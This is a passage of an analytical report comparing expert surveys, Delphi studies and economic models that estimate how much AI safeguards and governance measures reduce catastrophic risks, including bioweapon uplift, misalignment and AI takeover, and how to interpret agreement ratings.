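The group with AI did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages amount to five people in one and four in the other. Numbers this small can't rule out a moderate benefit from AI, but they do make it less likely that the benefit is as large as most forecasters expected.

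The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated what beginners could do with or without AI. They expected language models to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* similarly doubted that frontier models could help novices produce detailed experimental plans.

Some of the models in the trial had no biosecurity restrictions, so refusals probably don't fully explain the result. In mid-2025, models may have helped novices so little, at least with hands-on work, that closed weights and jailbreak protection had little to prevent. The trial didn't test screening, because the organisers supplied the participants' materials.

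Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The organisers had also shown the forecasters one another's forecasts, which may explain some of the change.

This doesn't mean that the 2025 estimates of 1.25% and 0.4% were too high, because they assumed a world in which AI had already given half of non-experts the ability to make influenza. The trial mainly shows that this world was further away than many people thought. In the later survey, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 50% of participants completed the core tasks. The median risk was 1.3%, very close to the earlier 1.25%. It was 0.7% if 25% of participants succeeded with AI and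 5% without it. The tasks were not the same as synthesising influenza, but most respondents expected success at one to go with success at the other.

After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the group with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Both forecasts are much closer to the institute's 10% scenario than to the 50% scenario behind its best-known figures.

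How much the safeguards reduce overall risk depends heavily on how likely the premise is. If there is a 20% chance that AI will have enabled half of non-experts by 2028, a 0.85-point reduction in that world contributes 0.17 points to the overall reduction in risk. If the chance is 2%, it contributes 0.017 points. The safeguards would also reduce risk somewhat in worlds where AI gives less help, and screening would be useful even if AI gave none.

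The trial is some reason to prefer the lower of those probabilities, but not a strong one, because it tested models that are now more than a year old. The 2025 participants had underestimated AI progress. They expected AI to match the virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. A government could wait for a trial with a more worrying result before making screening compulsory, and would lose only the protection that screening would have provided in the meantime. Waiting is riskier with open weights, because people would already have copies of a published model by the time a trial showed that it could help novices.

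## How large are the claimed effects across AI risks?

The Delphi study covers 24 risks, from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals, while the epidemic study covers only one. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the Delphi study with colleagues elsewhere. Respondents judged all 24 risks under the same two scenarios, so the claimed effects can be compared.

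Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of respondents ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

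For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT FutureTech, they did this once for business as usual, in which organisations and governments "continue their existing practices", and once for pragmatic mitigations, in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks. The catastrophic level included a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or intangible civilisation-scale harms such as global democratic collapse.

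| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |
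| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. The figures with mitigations are rounded to whole percentages, so the relative reductions could be off by a few points. The 17% baseline for environmental harm is from the trade outlet PPC Land.

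Competitive dynamics and environmental harm carry almost the same risk under business as usual, but with mitigations, environmental harm is tied for the highest risk in the table and competitive dynamics is the lowest. The order also depends on whether reductions are measured in points or as a percentage of the original risk. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities fall by almost the same number of points, but this is a 58% reduction for competitive dynamics and a 44% reduction for dangerous capabilities.

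Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations: the four at 11% or 12% in the table, and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment, at 11%. All 24 stayed above 5%. MIT's summary for general readers, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most risk-governance frameworks. Saeri and colleagues make the same argument, but also describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the harm scale could move a risk across that level. Sampling error could do the same. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation under business as usual runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, and if the interval with mitigations is even half as wide, 11% is indistinguishable from 10%.

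The figures are also means, so a few very worried respondents can raise them considerably. If 19 experts say 1% and one says 81%, the mean is 5%. One expert on discrimination put 70 points on "substantial" harm, 30 on "severe" harm and none on catastrophe, even under business as usual. The mean probability of catastrophe from discrimination was still above 5% with mitigations, so other experts must have given much higher estimates.

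The 24 probabilities also do not add up to an overall risk. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues caution against calculating the overall risk this way, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so adding the 9-point reduction to the 9.5-point one would count some averted catastrophes twice.

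### What the experts may have had in mind

The survey described the mitigations only briefly, so each expert had to imagine a policy package. Six people who tested the survey beforehand took the description to mean realistic measures for the near term, but many different policies would fit that. In the published comments, one expert on discrimination listed bias audits, more diverse training data and human oversight. An expert on toxic content expected better filters, pressure from advertisers and enforcement against harassment. Neither package would do much about cyberattacks, so the reductions estimated for different risks are effects of different policies.

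The wording may also explain why the largest relative reduction is for competitive dynamics. Racing is usually considered one of the harder problems for a government to solve because a country or company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest, as Saeri and colleagues note. But their scenario has organisations and governments in general making an effort, which a respondent could easily read as everyone slowing down together. The 58% would then estimate the effect of coordination that has already succeeded, and no single country's law could be expected to achieve nearly as much.

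Risks with high baselines tended to fall by more points. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, mitigations may already be under way, or a risk of 20% may fall further because it has more room to fall than a risk of 6%. The study's design cannot separate these explanations, but room to fall can't explain everything. Competitive dynamics and environmental harm started from almost the same baseline, yet one fell by nearly twice as many points as the other. Even this comparison is uncertain, because different people rated the two risks and only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm.

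Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which mitigations work, what they would cost or how feasible they are, and propose a separate Delphi study to find out. The comments on misalignment suggest that such a study would find plenty of doubt. According to a summary that the experts saw in the third round, scepticism was the dominant view, and one person expected current approaches to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". The experts' mean estimate of the risk nevertheless fell by almost half under "pragmatic mitigations". Perhaps the doubters were more inclined to write comments, or perhaps people who distrust today's methods still assumed that the mitigations would include better ones.

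Business as usual has also changed, because California's law on frontier AI took effect after the survey's last round ended. Business as usual may now include some of what the experts counted as mitigation.

### Beside the other numerical estimates

The Delphi reductions can be compared with the few other published figures for risk with and without some form of governance. Each of the last three rows of this table is one person's judgement.

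| Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Change in risk | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study: pragmatic mitigations, dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or equivalent | 2025–2030 | 21.5% to 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Delphi study: pragmatic mitigations, environmental harm | As above | 2025–2030 | 17% to 12% | 5 | 29% |
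| Epidemic study: model safeguards and mandatory screening | Human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 2028 only | 1.25% to 0.4% | 0.85 | 68% |
| Greenblatt: strong international cooperation instead of almost no effort | AI takeover | No fixed date | 75% to 7% | 68 | 91% |
| Christiano: a very good responsible scaling policy | AI catastrophe | No fixed date | No baseline given | Unknown | 90% |
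| Reply to Christiano: a strong treaty (later disowned) | AI catastrophe | No fixed date | 60% to 50% | 10 | 17% |

The estimates in the last column rest on different comparisons and assumptions, so their average, a reduction in risk of a little over half, is not the effect of any one policy on any one outcome. Greenblatt compares a huge effort with almost none, while the reply to Christiano adds a single treaty to efforts that may already be fairly strong. The epidemic study assumes that AI has given half of non-experts a dangerous skill, and the Delphi study makes no specific assumption about capabilities.

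Converting the figures to a common time horizon would make them only slightly easier to compare. If the epidemic study's annual risks stayed constant for five years, the cumulative risk would be about 6.1% without the safeguards and 2% with them. The absolute reduction would grow from 0.85 to 4.1 percentage points, but the relative reduction would still be about two-thirds. The studies also count different outcomes, which can't be converted in a similar way. For example, an epidemic that kills 200,000 people counts in the epidemic study, but it reaches the Delphi study's threshold only if it also does enough damage of some other kind.

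The death threshold used to define a catastrophe also affects how many percentage points a measure can remove, because a higher threshold lowers the starting risk. For roughly the same period, the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put the risk of catastrophe at only 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap between that estimate and their own partly to the tournament's threshold of about 800 million deaths, compared with their threshold of one million. They also acknowledge that their respondents were specialists without forecasting records, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

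Someone who thinks the Delphi baselines are ten times too high could still apply the 44% relative reduction to a 2.15% risk, which would lower it by about 0.95 percentage points. This assumes that the experts judged the mitigations well despite misjudging the danger, which is possible but untested.

### Why a decision needs the absolute figure

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) weighs the cost of AI safety work against the absolute reduction in risk it achieves. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

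In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and mitigation for a decade, at the end of which AI may or may not kill everyone. If they spend *x* on mitigation, the risk of extinction is

*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)*

where *δ₀* is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of the risk that money can remove at all, and *α* determines how quickly money removes it. Jones sets *δ₀* at 1% and *φ* at one half. He chooses *α* so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. This is not a very optimistic view of safety research, but because lives are worth so much, the best choice is still to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The risk then falls to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

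The next table changes only the baseline risk. In every row, a given share of GDP removes the same proportion of the risk.

| Extinction risk with no spending | Best spending per year | Risk with that spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Nothing | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | 1.2% |

By Jones's approximation, the first dollar of mitigation buys about $3 worth of safety when the baseline risk is 1%, but only 30 cents' worth when it is 0.1%. Solving his equation exactly gives a break-even baseline of about 0.25%. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2050 was below that point for superforecasters, at 0.03%, and above it for AI experts, at 1.1%. These forecasts cover a longer period than the decade Jones uses, but the two medians are so far apart that this hardly matters. On his other assumptions, the superforecasters'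 median implies spending nothing on mitigation, while the AI experts' median implies spending a large share of national income.

The effectiveness figures are Jones's own assumptions, not estimates collected from experts, and the results depend heavily on them. If money could remove only 20% of the risk instead of 50%, optimal spending would fall from 15.8% to 5.9% of GDP. If spending a year's GDP removed a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, optimal spending would be zero. To account for this uncertainty, Jones runs 10 million simulations with different values, in which optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is zero a third of the time. But he treats every value of *φ*, the removable share of the risk, from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so he assumes that half of the risk is removable on average. A reader who suspects that money can do little about misaligned AI has no reason to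 accept the 8.1% figure.

Jones is still fairly confident that spending should increase. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His minimum of 1% of US GDP would be over $310 billion a year. The cost could include lost output as well as research spending. Jones compares the cost with the roughly 4% of GDP that the US gave up in economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. The output lost to a licensing rule that delayed useful products could be counted in the same way.

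*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a higher figure because it assumes the spending would certainly remove the whole risk. It calculates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on estimates at the bottom of the range among AI experts. In Jones's model, no spending is worthwhile in some cases because the model also accounts for how much of the risk the money would remove.

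The surveys can't yet supply that missing information. Jones needs to know the risk at each level of spending, but the Delphi study covers only two scenarios and doesn't estimate the cost of the one with mitigations. It defines the mitigations as "cost-effective", so using its 9.5-point reduction to argue that they are worth their cost would be circular.

The Delphi definition of catastrophe further complicates such a calculation because its thresholds for deaths and financial damage differ greatly in value. At $10 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. A 9.5-point reduction in risk is therefore worth $950 billion if the experts were thinking of a catastrophe that just meets the threshold for deaths, but $9.5 billion if it just meets the threshold for damage. A $100 billion programme of mitigations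 would be well worth its cost in the first case but not in the second.

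## Which measures do experts endorse when asked for agreement?

The 272 experts in the Delphi study had to imagine what "pragmatic mitigations" might be. Agreement surveys name each measure separately, but respondents give no probabilities. The main surveys date from 2023 to 2025 and seem at first to contradict each other. In the earliest, 98% of respondents thought that AI developers should commission outside audits of their models. In the latest, a panel of American experts placed mandatory audits among the least promising ways to prevent a catastrophe.

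### What AI companies should do

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to say what "AGI labs" should do. The term covers companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence. Fifty-one experts answered between April 26 and May 8, 2023, and about half of them worked at such companies.

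The respondents rated up to 50 statements, 20 of them optional, on a scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2). The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or 13 to 22 seconds per statement. At that speed, one panel can rate dozens of measures, whereas the epidemic study took hours of each expert's time to assess a single package.

These are the statements closest to the proposals in public debate, along with the least popular of the 50:

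| AGI labs should... | Agree | Strongly agree | Disagree | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities | 98% | 86% | 0% | 1.88 |
| Commission outside audits before deploying powerful models | 98% | 84% | 2% | 1.80 |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92% | 75% | 4% | 1.61 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe enough | 84% | 57% | 14% | 1.25 |
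| Register large training runs with a state body | 78% | 37% | 10% | 1.06 |
| Notify a state body before deploying powerful models | 73% | 25% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 42% | 11% | 13% | 0.44 |

Averaged across the statements, 85% of respondents agreed and fewer than 5% disagreed. Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support, and most respondents who didn't agree with it were neutral or said they didn't know. None of the statements proposed a licence. The closest proposed notifying a state body before deployment, which would not give that body the power to refuse.

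Much of this agreement commits respondents to little, because the statements leave the hard questions open. The one on pausing applies only if "sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", and it doesn't specify how long the pause should last or who decides what is sufficient. People can agree with it whether they think a model already meets that condition or expect none to for decades. A strong supporter of open models can also accept the statement about open-sourcing if she believes that developers can easily show today's models to be safe. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but they call this "a feature, not a bug", since they wanted to find practices with broad support that others could then make concrete. They also gave no dates, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year or two and others of the period just before AGI.

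Respondents' familiarity with a measure also seems to have affected how strongly they agreed with it. Their mean agreement was 1.48 for the statement that labs should comply with information security standards, but only 1.00 for a similarly phrased statement about frameworks for managing risk across a whole company. A quarter of them answered "I don't know" to the second statement, and Schuett and colleagues think many had never heard of the frameworks it mentioned.

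The statements also concern what companies should do, not what the law should require of them. Averaged over all 50 statements, respondents from AGI labs agreed more strongly (1.54) than those from academia (1.16) or civil society (1.36), but they agreed less with informing governments in advance. They averaged 0.87 on registering large training runs, compared with 1.64 for academics, and 0.55 on notifying a state body before deployment, compared with 1.45. On pausing, they averaged 1.36, while both other groups averaged 1.91. With so few people in each group, none of these differences on single statements is statistically significant. Still, people who favour a practice at their own company could plausibly be less keen on involving the state, so 98% agreement on audits is weak evidence of support for an audit mandate.

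Twenty-one people attended a workshop accompanying the survey. When asked what stood in the way of better practices, they mentioned that a lab might give up profit for safety only if its competitors did the same. Participants repeatedly suggested that somebody would have to enforce the practices, for instance through outside auditors.

Around the same time, Rethink Priorities, a think tank, sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it had reason to believe were knowledgeable. It defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Support for such a goal would reveal even less about any one law than support for the statements above. Rethink Priorities provides the results on request and expects readers to follow its policy on sharing them.

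### Measures that the law requires

In a survey published in November 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked more directly what regulation would achieve. They asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four areas of risk. For each area, the experts rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that a measure would be effective, and they also chose ten of the measures. Uuk and colleagues told them to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent people oversaw it.

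Three measures were among those that experts most often agreed would be effective. Depending on the area of risk, 70% to 91% of experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment and 62% to 87% for outside audits before deployment. At least 91% of the experts considered every one of the 27 measures technically feasible.

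These figures are high but lower than those from 2023 for very similar practices. In the 2023 survey, 98% endorsed outside audits and risk assessments, and 96% endorsed reporting safety incidents. In 2024, 38% of the experts did not agree that audits would be effective in the area of risk where audits did worst, even assuming good execution and oversight.

The gap may be partly due to differences between the two panels, but they were also asked different questions. Someone can think that a company should submit to audits as a matter of good conduct and still doubt that auditors would do much about a particular danger. For example, an auditor who is good at finding security holes may be of little help against discrimination. The question about effectiveness is closer to asking how much a policy reduces risk, and experts responded to it less enthusiastically.

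The experts were told to assume good execution, so their answers concern the law at its best. An expert who thinks that regulators would never find enough competent auditors had to set that belief aside. A measure can also be "technically feasible" and still face other obstacles. For example, companies may know how to carry out a risk assessment while no legislature is willing to require one.

### Measures that have to pass

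Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) focused on feasibility in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study from RAND, an American policy research institute. They recruited 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy for a Delphi study in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, the experts judged whether each of 11 categories of law and policy could give people an incentive to act in ways that make an AI catastrophe less likely. The main examples of catastrophe were cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control.

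The experts considered most of the categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. They gave the highest ratings to incentives to find and disclose risks and to voluntary safety standards, and the lowest to mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

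The panellists' doubts about feasibility grew from the first round to the last. In a Delphi study, this can happen because the sceptics have better arguments, or because people move towards what they think is the group's view. The new administration that took office in Washington during the study may also have contributed. The panel was also small, with 24 people, so one person changing her mind moves a percentage by about four points.

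Romanosky and colleagues conclude that progress may depend on the states and on voluntary action by companies and other organisations. They suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and legal "safe harbors" to protect researchers who look for flaws in AI systems.

Events have supported the part about the states, even though the panel ranked compulsory audits among the least promising categories. Illinois enacted its law on compulsory audits in July 2026, about 17 months after the study's last round. This doesn't refute the panel, whose pessimism was mainly about Washington. But feasibility ratings need to specify a date and a legislature, and anyone using the 2025 ratings today should check what has changed.

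### Why both results can be right

The surveys differ most sharply over audits, and they also asked the most different questions about them.

| Study | What respondents judged | Assumption about enforcement | Result for audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | Whether AGI labs should commission them | None stated | 98% agreed |
| Uuk and colleagues | Whether they would be effective against each of four kinds of risk | Required by law, well executed and competently overseen | 62–87% agreed |
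| Romanosky and colleagues | Whether making them mandatory is desirable and feasible | Feasibility was part of the question | Among the least promising categories |

One expert could give all three answers without changing her mind. The example below uses invented numbers to show an expert's views on two measures, with reductions in catastrophe risk given in percentage points.

| | Mandatory audits | Incentives to disclose risks |
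|---|---|---|
| Reduction if everything works as intended | 3 | 0.5 |
| Share of that effect she expects in practice | 50% | 75% |
| Reduction if the measure is adopted | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Chance of adoption | 10% | 80% |
| Reduction after allowing for the chance of adoption | 0.15 | 0.3 |

She prefers audits to disclosure incentives by six to one when asked to assume a well-run law. But she may well prefer the incentives when asked which measure is more promising in present conditions, because they are worth twice as much to her as audits once she allows for weak enforcement and the chance that nothing passes.

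The relevant figure depends on who is deciding. A legislator with the casting vote should use the third row, because her vote settles whether the measure passes. For her, audits are four times as valuable, and their low chance of adoption is no reason to vote against them. She should still allow for poor enforcement, which Uuk and colleagues told the experts in their survey to ignore.

A campaigner with a limited budget needs to know how much a campaign would change the chance of adoption, so the last row isn't quite the right guide. If a campaign raised the chance for audits from 10% to 15%, the expected gain would be 0.075 points. To gain as much from the disclosure incentives, it would have to raise their chance from 80% to 100%. Romanosky and colleagues advise decision-makers to concentrate on the promising categories that don't need the federal government. That is sensible if effort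 spent on Congress changes nothing, but less obviously right if a campaign could improve the chances of an unlikely bill more than those of other measures.

Experts in a European study tended to consider the more desirable policies, including greater citizen participation, less probable and less feasible. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) invited 203 experts to a two-round Policy Delphi in mid-2024, and 29 took part. A Policy Delphi aims to bring out disagreements about policy, whereas an ordinary Delphi study usually looks for consensus. In the first round, the experts rated separately how likely and how desirable various future developments were, for example that the EU would set up citizen panels or other ways for the public to take part in governing AI.

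The sample was small, with only two respondents from industry in the first round and one in the second, and most of the policies had little to do with catastrophe. Only 18% of the panel expected AI to pose extreme risks to society within two decades. But the same people rated the same statements on both scales, so differences between panels can't explain the gap, though they might for the American and international surveys.

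The European experts also broadly agreed that keeping AI regulation effective as the technology changes depends more on how authorities implement and enforce the law than on its scope or technical details. If they are right, Uuk and colleagues held the most important practical factor constant when they asked people to assume good execution and oversight.

Feasibility doesn't explain all of the disagreement. RAND's experts were unsure whether most of the categories were desirable, whereas most respondents in the 2024 survey presumably found at least the audits desirable. Some of RAND's panel may have expected mandatory measures to do harm, by slowing useful research or by fixing requirements that soon go out of date. The outcomes differed too, since RAND asked about catastrophes and Uuk and colleagues covered a wider range of risks. A measure can work well against ordinary harm but do little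 to prevent catastrophes.

The surveys agree fairly well on the value of measures that bring problems to light. Reporting incidents and sharing security information did best in 2024, and incentives to find and disclose risks were one of RAND's two best categories. In 2023, 94% of respondents wanted AGI labs to have "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The 2024 experts rated a legal duty and RAND's rated an incentive, so the agreement doesn't extend to whether reporting should be compulsory. This result is still the least likely to depend on how a survey treats enforcement or which experts it recruited.

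### What agreement reveals about the size of an effect

Even where surveys agree, a measure that a high percentage of experts endorse may have only a tiny effect on risk. Suppose ten respondents all put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and consider three measures.

| Measure | Expected risk with the measure | Share who agree that it helps | Average reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine say 10%, one says 20% | 90% | 9 |
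| B | Nine say 19.9%, one says 20% | 90% | 0.09 |
| C | Six say 10%, four say 20% | 60% | 6 |

Measures A and B both get 90% agreement, although the typical respondent expects a reduction of 10 points from A and 0.1 points from B. Measure C would get much less agreement than B in a survey, but on average the respondents expect it to remove more than 60 times as much risk. The agreement percentage is the share of respondents who expect an effect above zero, or above whatever each of them considers worth mentioning. Ranking measures by agreement can therefore put them in the wrong order of effect.

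People can use "somewhat" and "strongly" agree to express how sure they are that a measure would help, as well as how much they think it would help. A respondent who is certain that incident reporting would reduce the risk by 0.1 points may strongly agree that it helps. She may also think that an international treaty has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by 10 points and a 40% chance of achieving nothing. She might then only somewhat agree that the treaty helps, even though she expects it to reduce the risk by 6 points on average. So the 2023 scores of 1.80 for audits and 1.06 for the registration of training runs don't show that respondents expected audits to prevent more harm.

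A statement that somebody *should* do something is slightly more informative, provided the respondent has weighed the cost. If we count only deaths and value each at $10 million, a rule that costs $1 billion is worth having when it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills a million people by at least 0.01 percentage points. A halt to AI development that costs $1 trillion would need to lower that risk by at least 10 points. We can therefore infer a good deal about the halt's effect from a respondent's endorsement, but almost nothing about the rule's.

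In principle, then, 92% support for pausing is more informative than 98% support for audits, but the 2023 statements did not mention the measures' drawbacks, and respondents who spent 20 seconds on each statement are unlikely to have worked them out. The pause also applied only if a company found dangerous capabilities in its own model. The risk is much higher than usual at that point, so stopping could be very valuable. How much such a commitment lowers the risk today depends on how likely companies are to detect the danger in time and then to stop, and the survey did not cover either.

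Ratings also don't show respondents' baseline estimates of the risk. Thirty-three of the respondents in 2023 allowed Schuett and colleagues to publish their names, including Toby Ord, whose baseline was 10%, and Holden Karnofsky, whose range ran from 10% to 90%. The individual answers are anonymous, but nobody disagreed that labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities. If both men ticked "strongly agree", as 44 of the 51 respondents did, each added the same two points to the total, whether he expected the tests to reduce the risk by 0.1 or 30 percentage points.

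## Do experts tell the measures apart?

In the 2023 survey of AGI labs' practices, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement on average. Perhaps nearly every practice on the list is worth having. But respondents may also have agreed with almost every statement because they favoured safety measures in general, in which case we can learn little from their answers about any particular measure.

To find out whether experts tell the measures apart, a researcher has to check whether one expert's ratings differ between measures by more than her answers would vary if she took the same survey twice. The researcher also has to check whether different experts put the measures in roughly the same order. Average ratings can't show either of these. If one expert rates three measures 9, 5 and 1, and another rates them 1, 5 and 9, every measure averages 5, although both experts see large differences.

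### Splitting the variation

Suppose three experts rate the effectiveness of three measures from 0 to 10.

| | Audits | Incident reporting | Licensing | Expert's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Expert B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Expert C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Measure's mean | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The usual way to measure the total variation is to take each rating's distance from the overall mean of 6, square it and add up the results. Here that gives 36, which splits into three parts:

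- Respondents: if every expert had given her own mean each time (three 8s, three 6s and three 4s), the total would have been 24.
- Measures: if every measure had received its own mean each time (three 7s, three 6s and three 5s), the total would have been 6.
- Remainder: the other 6 comes from ratings that neither set of means explains.

Two-thirds of the variation reflects how generous each expert is, and only a sixth reflects differences between measures that the experts agree on. The rest is a mix of personal opinion and noise. For example, Expert A is 2 points more generous than average and audits are 1 point more popular than average, so we would expect her to give audits a 9, but she gave them a 10. The extra point could reflect her opinion of audits or a careless answer, and we could only tell which by asking her again later.

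With just three experts, even the one-sixth could be due to chance. On standard statistical assumptions, differences this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the experts thought all the measures were equally good. The same pattern among 30 experts would be very hard to explain by chance.

A large share for respondents doesn't prove that they answered carelessly. Expert C may have thought hard about all three measures and concluded that none would achieve much.

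### What the published ratings show

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) mostly reports the 2024 agreement survey as the percentage of experts who gave each answer. Splitting the variation requires each expert's individual ratings, and the main results don't include such a split. But the percentages give some evidence that experts distinguished between the measures.

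Most of the 27 measures won majority support for at least some risks, so the survey does not separate good measures from bad ones very sharply. It shows clearer differences in which risks a measure works against. Depending on the area of risk, between 51% and 84% of the experts agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would be effective. For protecting whistleblowers, the range was only 66% to 75%. The same 76 people rated all four areas, so the 33-point range for filtering can't be due to different people answering. If they had simply approved of everything, support for filtering would have been about the same in every area.

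The feasibility figures are much less informative, because they count everyone who did not tick "not feasible" as accepting a measure. By this count, at least 91% accepted each one. The measure rejected most often, by 9%, was screening customers before giving them access to a model. Only 24 experts commented on feasibility, and their comments were more mixed than the percentages. For example, several doubted that developers could reliably make a model "unlearn" a dangerous skill, although only 8% had ticked "not feasible" for this measure.

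The 2026 MIT study by Saeri and colleagues covered a single package of mitigations, so it can show at most whether experts thought the package would work better against some risks than others. Mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale for all 24 risks. It looks as if the experts subtracted about the same amount each time.

Averaging partly explains the narrow range. An expert could lower mean severity by 0.44 points by moving 44 of her 100 percentage points down one level of harm, or by moving just 11 down four levels, from "catastrophic" to "negligible". These two changes have very different effects on the chance of catastrophe, and the study's catastrophe probabilities did fall by quite different proportions.

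Saeri and colleagues also found a statistically significant fall in severity for each of the 24 risks, but this doesn't show that the falls differed from one another. Their data is on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, so other researchers could test whether they did.

### Why ratings might bunch together

A halo effect is one possible reason for uniformly high ratings. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920 after studying how army officers rated their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. A respondent who wants more AI regulation might similarly give high ratings to anything that sounds like regulation. Researchers could detect this by adding a few measures that sound responsible but that specialists consider nearly useless. If respondents who want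 more regulation rated these highly too, their general attitude would be influencing at least some of their answers.

The scale may also be too short. In the 2023 survey, testing for dangerous capabilities averaged 1.88 out of 2, so even a far better measure could have scored only 0.12 higher. If the scale is the problem, many answers will fall in the top category but spread out when the same people use a scale with more room, such as percentage reduction in risk. A short scale is less likely to explain the 2024 results, because when Uuk and colleagues had 15 people rate 37 measures at a workshop before the main survey, no measure was rated "extremely effective", the top rating, by a majority.

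People can also be insensitive to scope: their answers hardly change with the size of what they are judging. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that 2,000 birds would be saved, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Experts may likewise favor audits without much regard for how extensive they are. A survey could test this by asking some experts about an audit law that covers three companies and others about one that covers thirty. Insensitivity may be weaker in ordinary governance surveys than in the bird study, because respondents can compare all the measures on the list, while each group in the bird study saw only one number.

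The measures in the survey may differ too little for experts to tell them apart. Uuk and colleagues looked for measures with a plausible link to lower risk and considered, among other things, whether experts had recommended them before. They then used the workshop to refine the list from 37 measures to 27. The five lowest-rated measures at the workshop were labels for AI-generated content, limits on deepfakes, restrictions on users with a history of misuse, a rule that two people must approve critical decisions, and ethics reviews. None is a separate item in the final survey, though the last two are part of a broader item on company governance, which 59% to 79% of experts considered effective. Putting the weakest measures back as separate items would show whether experts rate them lower than the rest.

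Finally, the measures might be about equally useful. If so, respondents would still rate them similarly after hours of thought and on a scale with no limit, and they would give different written reasons for each measure. Under a halo effect, they would be more likely to give the same general argument for every measure. Similar ratings after a few seconds' thought are compatible with all five explanations.

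### Questions that draw out differences

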